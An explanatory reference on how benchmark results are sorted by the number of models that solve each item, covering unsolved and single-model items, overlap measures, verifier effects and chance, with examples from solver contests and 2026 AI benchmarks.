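# Benchmark problems that no AI model solves, and problems that only one model solves

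## How benchmark items are sorted by the number of models that solve them

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The headline result for each model is its score, the share of the problems it gets right. Papers often add two counts across all the models they tested: how many problems no model solved, and how many exactly one model solved. The way researchers arrive at these counts helps explain why the number of unsolved problems may not show how much room a benchmark leaves for better models, and why a model that alone solves a problem may not have an ability the others lack.

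An item is one problem, question or task in a benchmark. The verifier is whatever decides if an attempt at the item passes, such as a set of software tests, a proof checker, an answer key or a judge. Item authors often supply their own answer, called a reference solution, which shows that the verifier accepts at least one answer. A model that has to act, for instance by running commands on a computer, works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, a budget and a loop to work in. In a January 2026 engineering post on evaluating such agents, Anthropic calls an item a task, the verifier a grader and each attempt a trial. It recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies between runs.

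A response matrix is a table of results with one row per item and one column per model, where 1 marks a pass and 0 marks a fail. An item's solve count is the sum of its row, which is the number of tested models that pass it. An unsolved item has a solve count of zero, but only for the models tested and under the stated conditions. A single-model item has a solve count of one. The difficulty frontier is the boundary between items that at least one tested model solves and items that none solves. Union coverage is the share of items that at least one tested model solves.

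### A small matrix worked by hand

Here is an invented benchmark of six items and four models, Matrix 1.

| Item | A | B | C | D | Solve count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Items passed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

Model A solves 4/6 of the items, or 67%, B solves 50%, and C and D solve 33% each. The histogram of solve counts has one item at zero, two at one, and one each at two, three and four. Item 6 is unsolved. Items 4 and 5 are single-model items. Only A, the strongest model, solves item 4, and only D, which is tied for weakest, solves item 5. Union coverage is 5/6, or 83%, which is higher than any single model's score. *ASlib* (2015), a library of data for choosing among algorithms, uses the term "virtual best solver" for an imaginary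 system that always picks the best solver for each instance. Such a system would score 83% here. The "single best solver" is the one with the best average over all instances, which here is A. In Matrix 1 the gap between the two is one item, item 5, which D solves and A does not.

Now move that one pass. Suppose D fails item 5 and passes item 2 instead, which gives Matrix 2.

| Item | A | B | C | D | Solve count |
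|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Items passed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

Every model has the same score as before, but there are now two unsolved items and one single-model item, and union coverage has dropped to 4/6, the same as A's score. Matrix 2 is an example of nested results, in which stronger models solve nearly everything that weaker models solve, and more. When the nesting is perfect, as it is here, the virtual best solver is the best model.

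The scores constrain the histogram a little. If h(k) is the number of items with solve count k, and s(j) is the number of items that model j passes, then the sum of k × h(k) over all k equals the sum of s(j) over all models, because both sums count the 1s in the matrix. This total is 11 in both tables. The number of items that at least one model solves is at least the best model's s(j), and at most the smaller of the sum of all the s(j) and the number of items. For these four models, it must be between 4 and 6. If B's three passes were on items 1, 5 and 6, no item would be unsolved, and the leaderboard would look the same.

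### The choice of models

Without A, the strongest model in Matrix 1, item 4 becomes unsolved because only A solved it. Item 3, which A and B solved, becomes a single-model item credited to B. A paper that tested only B, C and D would still report two single-model items, but they would be items 3 and 5 instead of 4 and 5.

If A stays and a fifth model, E, passes every item except item 5, then item 4 has two solvers and item 6 has one. The single-model items are now 5 and 6, so there are still two. In general, if a new model passes x items that were unsolved and y items that had one solver, the unsolved count falls by x and the single-model count changes by x − y. Adding models can't enlarge the unsolved set as long as the old results stand, but the single-model set can grow, shrink or be replaced entirely. Adding a near-copy of A would remove item 4 from the single-model set, even though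 we would have learned nothing new about A or the item.

A contest for SAT (Boolean satisfiability) solvers shows the same dependence with real programs. These solvers decide whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. *The SAT2002 Competition* (Simon, Le Berre and Hirsch, 2002) describes the contest, which had about 30 solvers and 2,300 formulas. The organisers gave an award to the smallest unsatisfiable formula that remained unsolved, an encoding of a circuit-checking problem with only 106 variables. One entrant, lsat, solved that family of formulas easily, but its results did not count because the organisers had disqualified it for a bug that gave wrong answers on other formulas. The corrected version solved the same family.

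### Attempts, budget, harness and verifier

The other conditions matter as much as the list of models. The 2002 contest, whose organisers published unusually full results, includes an example of each.

The organisers ran each randomised solver three times on the industrial and handmade formulas and counted a formula as solved if any run succeeded. They ran deterministic solvers once. Researchers testing AI models must also choose how many attempts to count, and some report pass@N, the share of items solved at least once in N attempts.

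In the first round, solvers had 40 minutes per formula in those two categories. The top five solvers in each category then had six hours each on a selection of the unsolved formulas. One handmade formula, which encodes the factoring of a number, was solved by no solver in the first round and by five in the second. The fastest, zchaff, took 2,738 seconds, longer than the first-round limit of 2,400. Most of the remaining formulas were harder to solve. Simon and colleagues write that 15 of 31 leftover industrial formulas were solved in the second round, but their own table lists 11 distinct ones, seven solved by one solver and four by two. The figure of 15 is the sum of the solve counts (7 × 1 + 4 × 2), which is easy to confuse with the number of formulas solved.

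For SAT solvers, the counterpart of a harness is the machine and the scripts that run them. The solver berkmin had a separate engine for large formulas, which its developers had tested on Windows and Solaris. On the contest's Linux machines it crashed on more than 100 formulas, though the organisers thought most of them were too hard for every solver anyway. To save time, the contest's scripts skipped the larger formulas in a series once a solver had failed a smaller one. An industrial formula called comb3 therefore entered the second round as unsolved, although berkmin and one other solver had never been run on it. In the second round they solved it in 1,025 and 1,772 seconds, both within the first round's time limit.

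A solver that answered "satisfiable" had to print an assignment, which a program can check, but the organisers asked for no proof of "unsatisfiable". Seven industrial formulas had only one solver in the second round. Nobody had known beforehand whether two of these were satisfiable, and zchaff's unproved answer is the only evidence that they are not. Evaluations of AI agents can also make the opposite error and reject a good solution. Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

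### Sorting by solve count in solver competitions

Researchers in automated reasoning sorted problems this way well before there were language models to test. TPTP, a library of test problems for automated theorem provers, appeared in 1993 and added difficulty ratings in 1997. A problem's rating is the share of systems that fail on it, counting only systems that no other system subsumes. One system subsumes another if it solves everything the other solves and something more. Problems that all the counted systems solve are rated 0 and labeled "easy", those that none solve are rated 1 and labeled "unsolved", and the rest are labeled "difficult".

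The filter has odd effects on small matrices. In Matrix 1, A subsumes B and C, so only A and D count. Items 2, 3, 4 and 5 all get a rating of 0.5, even though their solve counts range from three to one. In Matrix 2, only A remains, so item 4 is rated easy even though three of the four models fail it. The rating therefore measures difficulty for the best systems of the day, and weak systems cannot inflate it. It also depends on which systems are eligible. A specialist prover called EQP solved the Robbins problem, a famous question in algebra, in 1996, but the problem still had a rating of 1 in the library's 2023 release because no general-purpose prover had solved it.

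Simon and colleagues applied these ideas to SAT and listed the formulas that only one solver had solved in the first round. The industrial list had 25 formulas. The solver 2clseq solved 11 of them, including eight from one family of randomly generated circuits, which suggests a method suited to that family more than general strength. *A Parsimony Tree for the SAT2002 Competition* (Purdom, Le Berre and Simon, 2005) found that 12 of the 20 solvers without disqualifying errors could each solve some problem that all the others could not, so the sets of problems they solved were far from nested.

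By 2005, the SAT Competition had begun to give more points for problems that few solvers solved. The tentative scoring plan in its *Overview of the competition* (2005) gave each problem a purse of 1,000 points, split equally among its solvers, so a lone solver took all 1,000. Further purses rewarded speed and breadth. On Matrix 1, the per-problem rule gives A about 2,083 points, D 1,250, B 1,083 and C 583. D overtakes B despite solving fewer items, entirely because of item 5. In a later discussion of scoring for the 2009 contest, the SAT Competition noted the drawback that such a score depends on which solvers are being evaluated.

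This way of reporting results, now familiar from AI papers, was in use by the mid-2010s. *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp'15* (2016) covers a contest in program synthesis, which means generating programs that meet a formal specification. For each category, it plots the total number of problems, the number solved by at least one solver, and the number solved by only one. In the general track, the winner solved 179 of 309 problems and the runner-up 139, and each solved many that no other entrant did.

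Organisers also began using earlier results to choose the next test. ICCMA is a competition for programs that work out which arguments can be accepted together in a network of arguments that attack one another. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) describes how the 2017 contest followed the practice of SAT and planning contests. For each of three groups of tasks, the organisers ran three good solvers from the 2015 contest on the candidate problems. They picked solvers with different methods so that no single approach would determine the difficulty scale.

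| Class | Result of the three 2015 solvers |
|---|---|
| Very easy | All finish in under 6 seconds |
| Easy | All finish in under 60 seconds |
| Medium | All finish in under 10 minutes |
| Hard | At least one finishes in 20 minutes |
| Too hard | None finishes in 20 minutes |

Each problem went into the first class whose condition it met, so "hard" mixes problems that one solver finished with problems that all three finished slowly. The number of too-hard problems also depended on the task. Out of about 4,000 problems, 514 were too hard when the solvers had to list every solution of a demanding kind, and none were when they had to find the one solution of a simpler kind. Gaggl and colleagues deliberately kept 50 too-hard problems in each set of 350 where they had any. They also point out that a 2014 planning contest graded difficulty using its own participants, which risks biasing the selection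 towards those systems.

Theorem-proving contests made the opposite choice and left out unsolved problems. For several divisions of one edition, CASC-28, the organisers drew TPTP problems with ratings from 0.21 to 0.99, which excluded both the unsolved problems and the easiest ones. An item that every system fails, or that every system passes, cannot separate stronger systems from weaker ones. A benchmark made up mostly of items that every system passes is close to saturation, where scores no longer separate the systems of interest. The argument for keeping some unsolved items is that the next system may solve them.

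### Two readings of each count

An unsolved item may be a sound problem that is too hard for the tested models and leaves room for progress, or it may be defective. Simon and colleagues found formulas that their authors had wrongly declared satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A comparable mistake in an AI benchmark, such as a wrong answer key or a test that rejects correct work, would keep an item's solve count at zero however good the models became.

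An item that only one model solves is open to a similar doubt, because the model may have a capability the others lack, or it may have succeeded by chance in one run, used a better harness or a larger budget, or had the answer in its training data. In the 2017 argumentation contest, one track had 50 problems that only the solver argmat-sat answered and 29 that only the solver ConArg answered. The organisers could verify 49 of argmat-sat's answers and none of ConArg's. When they had no other way to check an answer, they compared it with what most solvers said, but they couldn't do this when only one solver had answered. They gave ConArg the points.

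## Counts from one scored run per model

Two benchmarks published in 2026, KWBench and AutoformBench, have one scored run per model, so their response matrices record which tasks each model passed on a single occasion. KWBench, which consists of professional tasks, has 44 tasks that exactly one of the eight models compared passed, and each of the eight was the only one to pass at least two tasks. AutoformBench, which consists of mathematical proofs, has 66 tasks with exactly one solver, but the same model solved all of them.

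### Scattered successes on professional tasks

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) has 223 tasks meant to test whether a model notices what kind of problem a work situation poses when nobody points it out. In one, an employer has offered a job candidate $180,000 and can go up to $195,000, but the candidate claims to have a competing offer of $210,000. The case file contains hints that this offer is exaggerated or less attractive than it sounds, such as a figure above the market range for the role. To pass, a response must, among other things, advise against jumping straight to $195,000 and identify at least two signs of a bluff.

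Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria, five of them mandatory. A response that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero. One that meets all five gets 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for the other ten. Only the mandatory criteria decide whether a task counts as passed. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion in isolation.

Maloo ran 16 models three times each and kept the run with the highest overall score for each model. Unlike pass@3, this leaves one attempt per model at each task in the matrix, though it favours lucky runs. A model's best and worst runs typically differed by one to three percentage points.

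Claude Opus 4.6 came first, passing 61 (27.9%) of the 219 tasks for which it has a result. GPT-5.4 came second with 47 of 223. Maloo used eight of the 16 models for the solve counts.

| Solve count among eight models | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 110 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 3 to 7 | 45 |
| 8 | 2 |

Of the 223 tasks, 113 (50.7%) were passed by at least one of the eight chosen models, nearly double the best model's score. Exactly one of the eight passed 44 of these tasks, more than for any other number of models, and no model passed most of the 44. The other eight models passed three tasks that the chosen eight missed, including a hostage negotiation and a pharmacy triage. None of the 16 models passed the remaining 107 tasks.

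### Measuring overlap and coverage

The Jaccard overlap, a common measure of how far two models solve the same items, is the number of items both solve divided by the number at least one solves. It ranges from 0 for no shared items to 1 for identical sets. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have 26 passed tasks in common, while Opus passes 35 that GPT-5.4 fails and GPT-5.4 passes 21 that Opus fails, so their overlap is 26/82, or 31.7%. The mean over all pairs of the eight models is 29.3%, and no pair exceeds 45%.

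A low Jaccard overlap can mean that two models solve different tasks, or that one solves many more. Had Opus passed all 47 of GPT-5.4's tasks, the overlap would still have been 47/61, or 77%. Containment, the share of the weaker model's solved tasks that the stronger model also solves, avoids this problem. Here it is 26/47, or 55%.

Another useful baseline is independence. If two models with pass rates r and s succeed independently, together they should solve r + s − rs of the items. For Opus and GPT-5.4 this gives 0.274 + 0.211 − 0.058 = 0.427, or about 95 tasks, but they solve only 82. Their successes therefore overlap more than independence would predict, but much less than nesting would. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that review work for known errors. Pairs of reviews found fewer distinct errors than independent reviewers would have, even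 though 59% of the errors found by one pair came from only one of its two reviews. The paper also notes that any two imperfect, non-identical detectors will together find more than either does alone. So if two models together solve more tasks than the better one does alone, that is weak evidence that they have different strengths.

For more than two models, Maloo used greedy set cover, which starts with the model that solves the most tasks and then repeatedly adds whichever model solves the most tasks not yet covered. Opus covers 61 tasks, GPT-5.4 adds 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adds 13, which makes 95. The next five models add between two and eight each, for a total of 113. The order can differ from the leaderboard. GLM-5 Turbo passes 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35, but Gemini is added third because it solves more of the tasks that Opus and GPT-5.4 miss. This method may not find the best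 group of a given size, but the total for all eight models is the same in any order.

### The argument for complementary models

From these figures, Maloo concludes that ability on such tasks does not lie on a single scale and that an agent should send different tasks to different models. In Maloo's comparison of the two leaders, the tasks that Opus passes and GPT-5.4 fails tend to require spotting conflicts of interest or patterns hidden in raw data. Tasks with the opposite result more often involve strategy and dealing with senior colleagues.

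One task that only Opus passed is about the last day of a football season. A team that is certain to be relegated can still create a three-way tie by winning. This changes the tiebreak rule and decides which of two other teams survives, so the relegated team's match must be played at the same time as theirs. Only GPT-5.4 passed a task about a one-off, irreversible bet in which maximising expected value is the wrong rule.

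These descriptions are plausible, but Maloo sorted the successes into themes after seeing them, and the groups are small. Of Opus's 35 tasks, four involve conflicts of interest and five are operations problems. Maloo concedes that the low overlap does not rule out a single underlying scale measured with noise.

The paper argues that noise in the mandatory criteria is not the main explanation for the results. Among responses that pass, the eight models' average scores are close together, from 76.6% to 84.1%, and Maloo says a noisy filter would have spread them out. This doesn't follow, because a filter that let responses through at random would also leave similar averages if the models write reports of similar quality.

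Maloo writes that sending tasks to the right model would raise coverage from 54% to 100% of the solvable set. That set contains only the tasks that at least one of the eight models passed, so a perfect choice of model reaches 100% by definition. Nobody has built a system that makes this choice before seeing the results. *LiveUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of app workflows, says that its union of the models' successes is selected after the runs and "is not an evaluated ensemble".

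### Nested successes on Lean proofs

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The theorems come from 24 advanced sources, mostly university course notes. Human experts wrote each theorem as a formal statement, and the model has to prove it. The researchers chose material that Lean's standard library doesn't cover, so a model usually has to write missing definitions and prove intermediate results first.

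The model receives the textbook's informal proof and can edit files, search the library and run Lean on its drafts. It has no internet access and may spend up to $200 per task. When it finishes, a separate program copies its proof into a clean workspace and checks that the model has not changed the original statement or added assumptions. An independent checker then rechecks the proof.

GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 211, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the fewest, 150. All nine models solved 129 tasks, none solved 59, and some but not all solved the remaining 153. Only Astra solved 66 of those 153. Other models solved just one task that Astra missed, which came from a course on elliptic curves. At least two of them must have solved it, since Astra was the only model that solved any task alone.

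To test for nesting, Arnal and colleagues computed containment for all 36 pairs of models. In 30 pairs, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved. In the median pair, the lower-scoring model solved only two tasks that the other did not. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash are a typical case. Both solved the same 173 tasks, Sol alone solved another 28, and Gemini alone solved another 6, so containment is 173/179, or 97%.

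The 95% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because all nine models solve the same 129 tasks. Any stronger model must therefore solve at least 129 of the 150 tasks that Opus 4.8 solves, which already makes containment 86%. A better check is to calculate what the solve counts would be if each benchmark's models kept their scores but were perfectly nested. The number of tasks solved by at least one model would then equal the best score, the number solved by only one model would equal the gap between the top two scores, and the number solved by all would equal the lowest score.

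| Tasks solved by | KWBench, actual | KWBench, if nested | AutoformBench, actual | AutoformBench, if nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model | 113 | 61 | 282 | 281 |
| Exactly one model | 44 | 14 | 66 | 70 |
| Every model | 2 | 30 | 129 | 150 |

AutoformBench is close to perfect nesting on the first two lines and fairly close on the third, while KWBench is far from it on all three.

Arnal and colleagues interpret this as a largely shared order of difficulty, with stronger models getting further along it. As further evidence, they report that tasks solved by fewer models tend to need longer proofs, with a correlation of −0.84 between the length of Astra's proof and the number of solvers. This correlation covers only the tasks Astra solved and reflects how Astra writes proofs, but it is consistent with a shared order of difficulty. They also found little sign that models specialise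 by field, although the fields differ greatly in difficulty. On tensor categories, Astra solved all 13 tasks and the next best model solved five. On high-dimensional statistics, three models solved all 25 tasks and the weakest solved 21.

### Possible reasons for the contrast

One difference between the two studies is Astra's large lead on AutoformBench, which explains the number of single-model tasks there but not the nesting. The other eight models together solve 216 tasks, only five more than Opus 5 solves by itself. All eight pairs that include Astra pass the 95% test easily, but so do 22 of the 28 pairs without it.

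How Maloo chose the models also made only a modest difference. Maloo chose the eight on KWBench by how much they add to coverage, which favours models with unusual successes, but choosing by score would have given nearly the same list. The eight are the top seven by tasks passed plus Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks ninth and replaces a model with one more pass. Leaving out the other eight models probably matters more. Some of them may have passed tasks among the 44, which would then have more than one solver, but Maloo gives no single-model count for all 16.

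The five mandatory criteria are a more serious candidate. A response with an independent 60% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ = 0.078). Small differences between responses can then decide whether a model passes. The criteria are not actually independent, because a response that recognises the central problem tends to meet several at once.

However, AutoformBench also requires every part of an answer to be correct. About a third of its tasks contain more than one proof to complete. These tasks have a median of five proofs and a maximum of 59, and a model fails the task if any proof is missing. An all-or-nothing rule therefore doesn't scatter successes by itself. One important difference may be that a model working in Lean can test every part of its answer and keep going until the checker accepts it, while a model answering a KWBench task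 never sees the criteria.

Arnal and colleagues gave Sol and Gemini the 230 tasks with a single proof to fill in, but allowed only one answer per task, with no tools or feedback. Sol solved six and Gemini solved three, with no task solved by both. With tools, Sol solved 163 of those tasks and Gemini solved 148. Nine successes are too few to prove much, but the lack of overlap hints that feedback contributes to the nesting.

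Judge error is another possible cause. Suppose a response deserves to pass all five criteria on KWBench, but the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. The response would then fail the task 23% of the time. If two models both gave such a response, the judge would pass exactly one of them 35% of the time, making the models appear to differ in ability when they didn't. Maloo used a single judge and lists not checking it against other judges as a limitation. A Lean checker makes essentially no errors of this kind.

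If the judge were the whole explanation, other benchmarks with mechanical verifiers should also show nested results. Several do not.

In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 1,000 unfinished proofs from real Lean projects. The best system solved 30.3% and all systems together solved 35.7%. The authors call the systems complementary, but the systems ranged from fixed proof commands to language models that had 32 separate attempts or up to 16 rounds of feedback. The fixed commands solved some tasks that no language model did. Two versions of the same model, one with a search tool and one without, each solved tasks that the other missed. This suggests that varied systems can produce complementary results even when the verifier is reliable.

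Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 cancer-treatment decisions and scored the answers with a fixed set of rules rather than a language model. Other models still solved many items that the best model missed. The best model answered 34.2% of the items correctly, while at least one of the nine was correct on 57.9%. No model was correct on the remaining 42.1%, and all nine were correct on only 3.9%.

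A scorer of this kind gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict may be wrong. For many items, it compares the wording of the model's answer with that of the reference answer. For 419 colorectal cancer cases, it checks for the drugs the patient's doctors used, and the authors acknowledge that published cases over-represent unusual treatments. In 66.4% of those cases, no model was marked correct, compared with 35.7% of the items based on treatment guidelines.

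The table below gives the ratio of union coverage to the best score for six benchmarks, where 1.00 means the other systems add almost nothing. KWBench's best score is given as a share of all 223 tasks. *LEVI* (2026), a benchmark of image models, reports a full histogram of how many models solve each task. Of its 1,375 tasks, 243 are solved by no model, 170 by exactly one and 42 by all ten.

| Source | Items and verifier | Systems | Best system | Any system | Ratio |
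|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | Lean proofs, proof checker | 9 | 82.4% | 82.7% | 1.00 |
| Letson and colleagues | Lean proofs, proof checker | 12 | 30.3% | 35.7% | 1.18 |
| *LEVI* | Images, pass or fail | 10 | 58.7% | 82.3% | 1.40 |
| *LiveUIBench* | App workflows, programmed checks | 17 | 19.6% | 32.2% | 1.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cancer decisions, fixed rules | 9 | 34.2% | 57.9% | 1.69 |
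| Maloo | Professional tasks, model as judge | 8 | 27.4% | 50.7% | 1.85 |

The two Lean benchmarks have the lowest ratios and the one known to use a model as judge has the highest, which fits the verifier explanation. But the benchmarks differ in many other ways, including how many systems they cover and how hard the tasks are. Difficulty matters because the ratio cannot exceed 1.21 when the best system solves 82% of the items.

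### The same answers under four judges

The effect of the verifier is clearer when different verifiers judge the same answers. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 82 open research problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven systems each submitted one answer per problem. There were no known solutions to compare against, so four language models that were also contestants independently reviewed every answer and decided whether it fully solved the problem.

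The number of problems that at least one system solved ranges from 13 to 16, depending on the reviewer. Eighteen problems have an answer that at least one reviewer accepted, but only ten have an answer that all four accepted. That leaves 64 problems unsolved if one reviewer's acceptance is enough, and 72 if all four must accept the same answer.

There is more disagreement over which systems deserve the credit than the totals show. The published counts add up to the following numbers of answers judged solved.

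| Reviewer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other five systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 5 | 24 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9 | 5 | 22 | 36 |

GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the most answers from Astra, which is also an OpenAI model, and by far the fewest from the five systems made by other companies. It may be biased towards OpenAI's models or better at catching errors in the other answers, and there is no way to tell which without expert review.

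The choice of reviewer changes both the scores and the pattern of which systems solve which problems, even though the answers are the same. With GPT-5.6 Sol as reviewer, Astra solves 15 problems and the other systems solve at most one that it doesn't, so the results look much like AutoformBench's. With Qwen3.8-Max or GLM-5.3 as reviewer, Astra solves nine and the others solve at least four that it doesn't, so the systems look complementary.

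One problem is to determine whether a formula for counting certain arrangements of arrows on a network becomes accurate as each point gains more connections, however large the network is. Astra found an error bound that does not depend on the network's size, and all four reviewers accepted its proof. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, accepted no other system's answer to this problem. On another problem, about whether the values of a particular function are algebraic integers, Qwen3.8-Max accepted all seven answers. Li and colleagues caution that the reviewers may share errors, so even unanimous approval does not establish that a proof is correct.

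### Causes and repeatability

A response matrix directly shows overlap (how far models solved the same items) and concentration (how the items that only one model solved are divided among models). On AutoformBench, one model solved all 66 of these single-model items, while on KWBench, the 44 single-model items are divided among eight models. The matrix doesn't show why a model passed or failed.

Part of Astra's lead could come from persistence. When a model reported failure before spending 10% of its budget, the AutoformBench harness usually prompted it to keep working. Astra solved 12 of its 281 tasks after such a prompt, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 41 of its 179. Of the 1,369 failed runs across all models, 1,327 ended because the model stopped trying and 42 because it ran out of money. Some model might therefore have solved some of the unsolved tasks if it had kept going.

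An unsolved task may also be impossible. The experts on AutoformBench wrote the theorem statements but no formal proofs, so the 59 unsolved tasks have no reference solution in Lean. The researchers found two missing factors of one half in one textbook formula and corrected the statement before using it. If they missed a similar mistake elsewhere, that statement would be false and no model could prove it. Letson and colleagues say they do not know how many of their unfinished proofs are impossible, and suggest trying to prove the negation of each statement to find out.

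The 107 unsolved tasks on KWBench raise a similar question. Maloo checked the criteria against imagined responses of varying quality but did not test whether human experts could pass. One task that all 16 models failed is to give the goals of a performance improvement plan for a difficult engineer who once sued a former employer. Under a mandatory criterion, the response must also explain that the goals must create a legally defensible record. A response that only listed excellent goals would fail, despite providing everything requested in the prompt.

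A single run also cannot show whether a model would succeed again. *LEVI* states that its counts do not estimate success under repeated sampling, and the same is true of every table in this section. Arnal and colleagues reran two models on some tasks and got mostly stable results. Maloo ran every model three times but published the solve counts for only the best run, so it is unclear how many of the 44 lone successes a model could repeat. It is also unclear how much of the 50.7% coverage comes from using eight different models, since eight runs of Opus 4.6 alone would also have covered more problems than a single run does.

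## How many such items chance alone would produce

When several models each get one attempt at each hard item, some items will have exactly one solver even if the models are identical. Suppose M models each have the same probability p of passing an item, and their attempts are independent. The probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^M. The probability that one particular model passes and the others fail is p(1 − p)^(M−1). Any of the M models could be the one that passes, so the probability of exactly one solver is M·p·(1 − p)^(M−1).

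If eight models each independently have a p = 5% chance of passing an item, the chance that none passes is 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the chance that exactly one does is 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷, or 28%. In a benchmark of 100 such items, about 28 would be solved by only one model, even though no model has an ability the others lack. If retested on the same item, each lone solver would pass again only 5% of the time.

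| Pass rate of each of eight models | No solver | Exactly one solver | Chance that the lone solver passes again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 5% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 39% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% | 50% |

The share of single-model items is highest when p = 1/M. This maximum is 39% for eight models and never drops below 37% for any number of models. Luck alone can therefore produce many single-model items on a hard benchmark.

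### The selection effect

An item counts as single-model only if one model passed it, so that model's recorded pass rate on such items is 100% by construction, which overstates its true rate. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of passing each of 1,000 items. In one run it would pass about ten and appear able to solve them, but in a second run it would most likely fail all ten.

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be inflated by luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, using results for 173 systems. They repeatedly drew random samples of 268 tasks, ranked the systems on each sample, and compared the winner's score on that sample with its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the 79.2% score shared by the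 two leaders was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the benchmark's 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

That distortion is small because a leaderboard score averages over hundreds of tasks. A single cell of a response matrix records the result of one attempt, so luck can change it from 0 to 1. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Xu and colleagues estimate the effect of data noise, but lone successes depend on prediction noise, which Wang found is usually the larger of the two when comparing models.

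*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, shows how often a single pass can mislead. In one setting, a Gemini model made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. It passed 19 tasks at least once but passed no task all eight times.

### Letting difficulty vary on KWBench

The formulas above treat all items as equally hard, which is clearly wrong for KWBench. Its eight chosen models passed 314 times in 8 × 223 = 1,784 attempts, or 17.6%, counting the seven missing results as failures. If every task had that pass rate, about 47 tasks would be unsolved and 81 would have one solver, but the actual numbers are 110 and 44.

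A beta-binomial model allows tasks to vary in difficulty. Each task's pass rate is drawn from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. All the AI models share the same rate on a given task, so they are treated as equally able. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) similarly used beta distributions to describe how one model's pass rate varies across problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the mean and for the chance of no success in n attempts.

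The following fit is this reference's own calculation from Maloo's published counts.

1. The mean pass rate is α/(α + β), which must equal 314/1,784 = 0.176.
2. The chance that all eight models fail is the product of (β + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to 7. It must equal 110/223 = 0.493.
3. If α + β is 2, the product is 0.506, and if α + β is 2.2, it is just under 0.493. The solution is α + β ≈ 2.19, which gives α ≈ 0.386 and β ≈ 1.806.
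4. To get from the expected number of tasks with k solvers to the number with k + 1, multiply by (8 − k)/(k + 1) × (α + k)/(β + 7 − k). Starting from 110 unsolved tasks, the number with one solver is 110 × 8 × 0.386/8.806 ≈ 39. The number with two is 39 × 3.5 × 1.386/7.806 ≈ 24.

| Solve count | Observed | Same pass rate for every task | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 47 | 110 (fitted) |
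| 1 | 44 | 81 | 39 |
| 2 | 22 | 61 | 24 |
| 3 to 7 | 45 | 34 | 48 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The fit uses only the total number of passes and the number of unsolved tasks, but it comes close to the other counts. The difference between 44 and 39 is about what chance would produce.

If the models differ only by luck, the same parameters predict the results of a second run. On a task that only one of the eight models passed, the expected pass rate is (α + 1)/(α + β + 8), or about 14%, so the lone solvers would repeat about six of their 44 successes. If all eight models tried the 110 unsolved tasks again, about 23 would get at least one pass.

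### Luck or stable specialisation

The good fit doesn't show that KWBench's lone successes were lucky, because solve counts don't depend on which model passed. If each of the 44 tasks had one model that always passed it and seven that always failed, the histogram would be the same, but all 44 successes would recur in a second run instead of the about six expected by chance.

The fit is also based on the false assumption that the eight models are equally able. If they were, their totals would typically fall within about five passes of the average of 39. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61, more than four standard deviations above the average. The solve counts still match because they do not record which model did well.

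Running each AI model more than once on the same tasks would help show whether models specialise. In a beta-binomial model, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(α + β + 1), which is 0.31 here and estimates how closely the results of two different AI models agree. If two runs of the same AI model agreed much more closely than that, each would have stable strengths of its own, but if they agreed no more closely, there would be no sign of specialisation.

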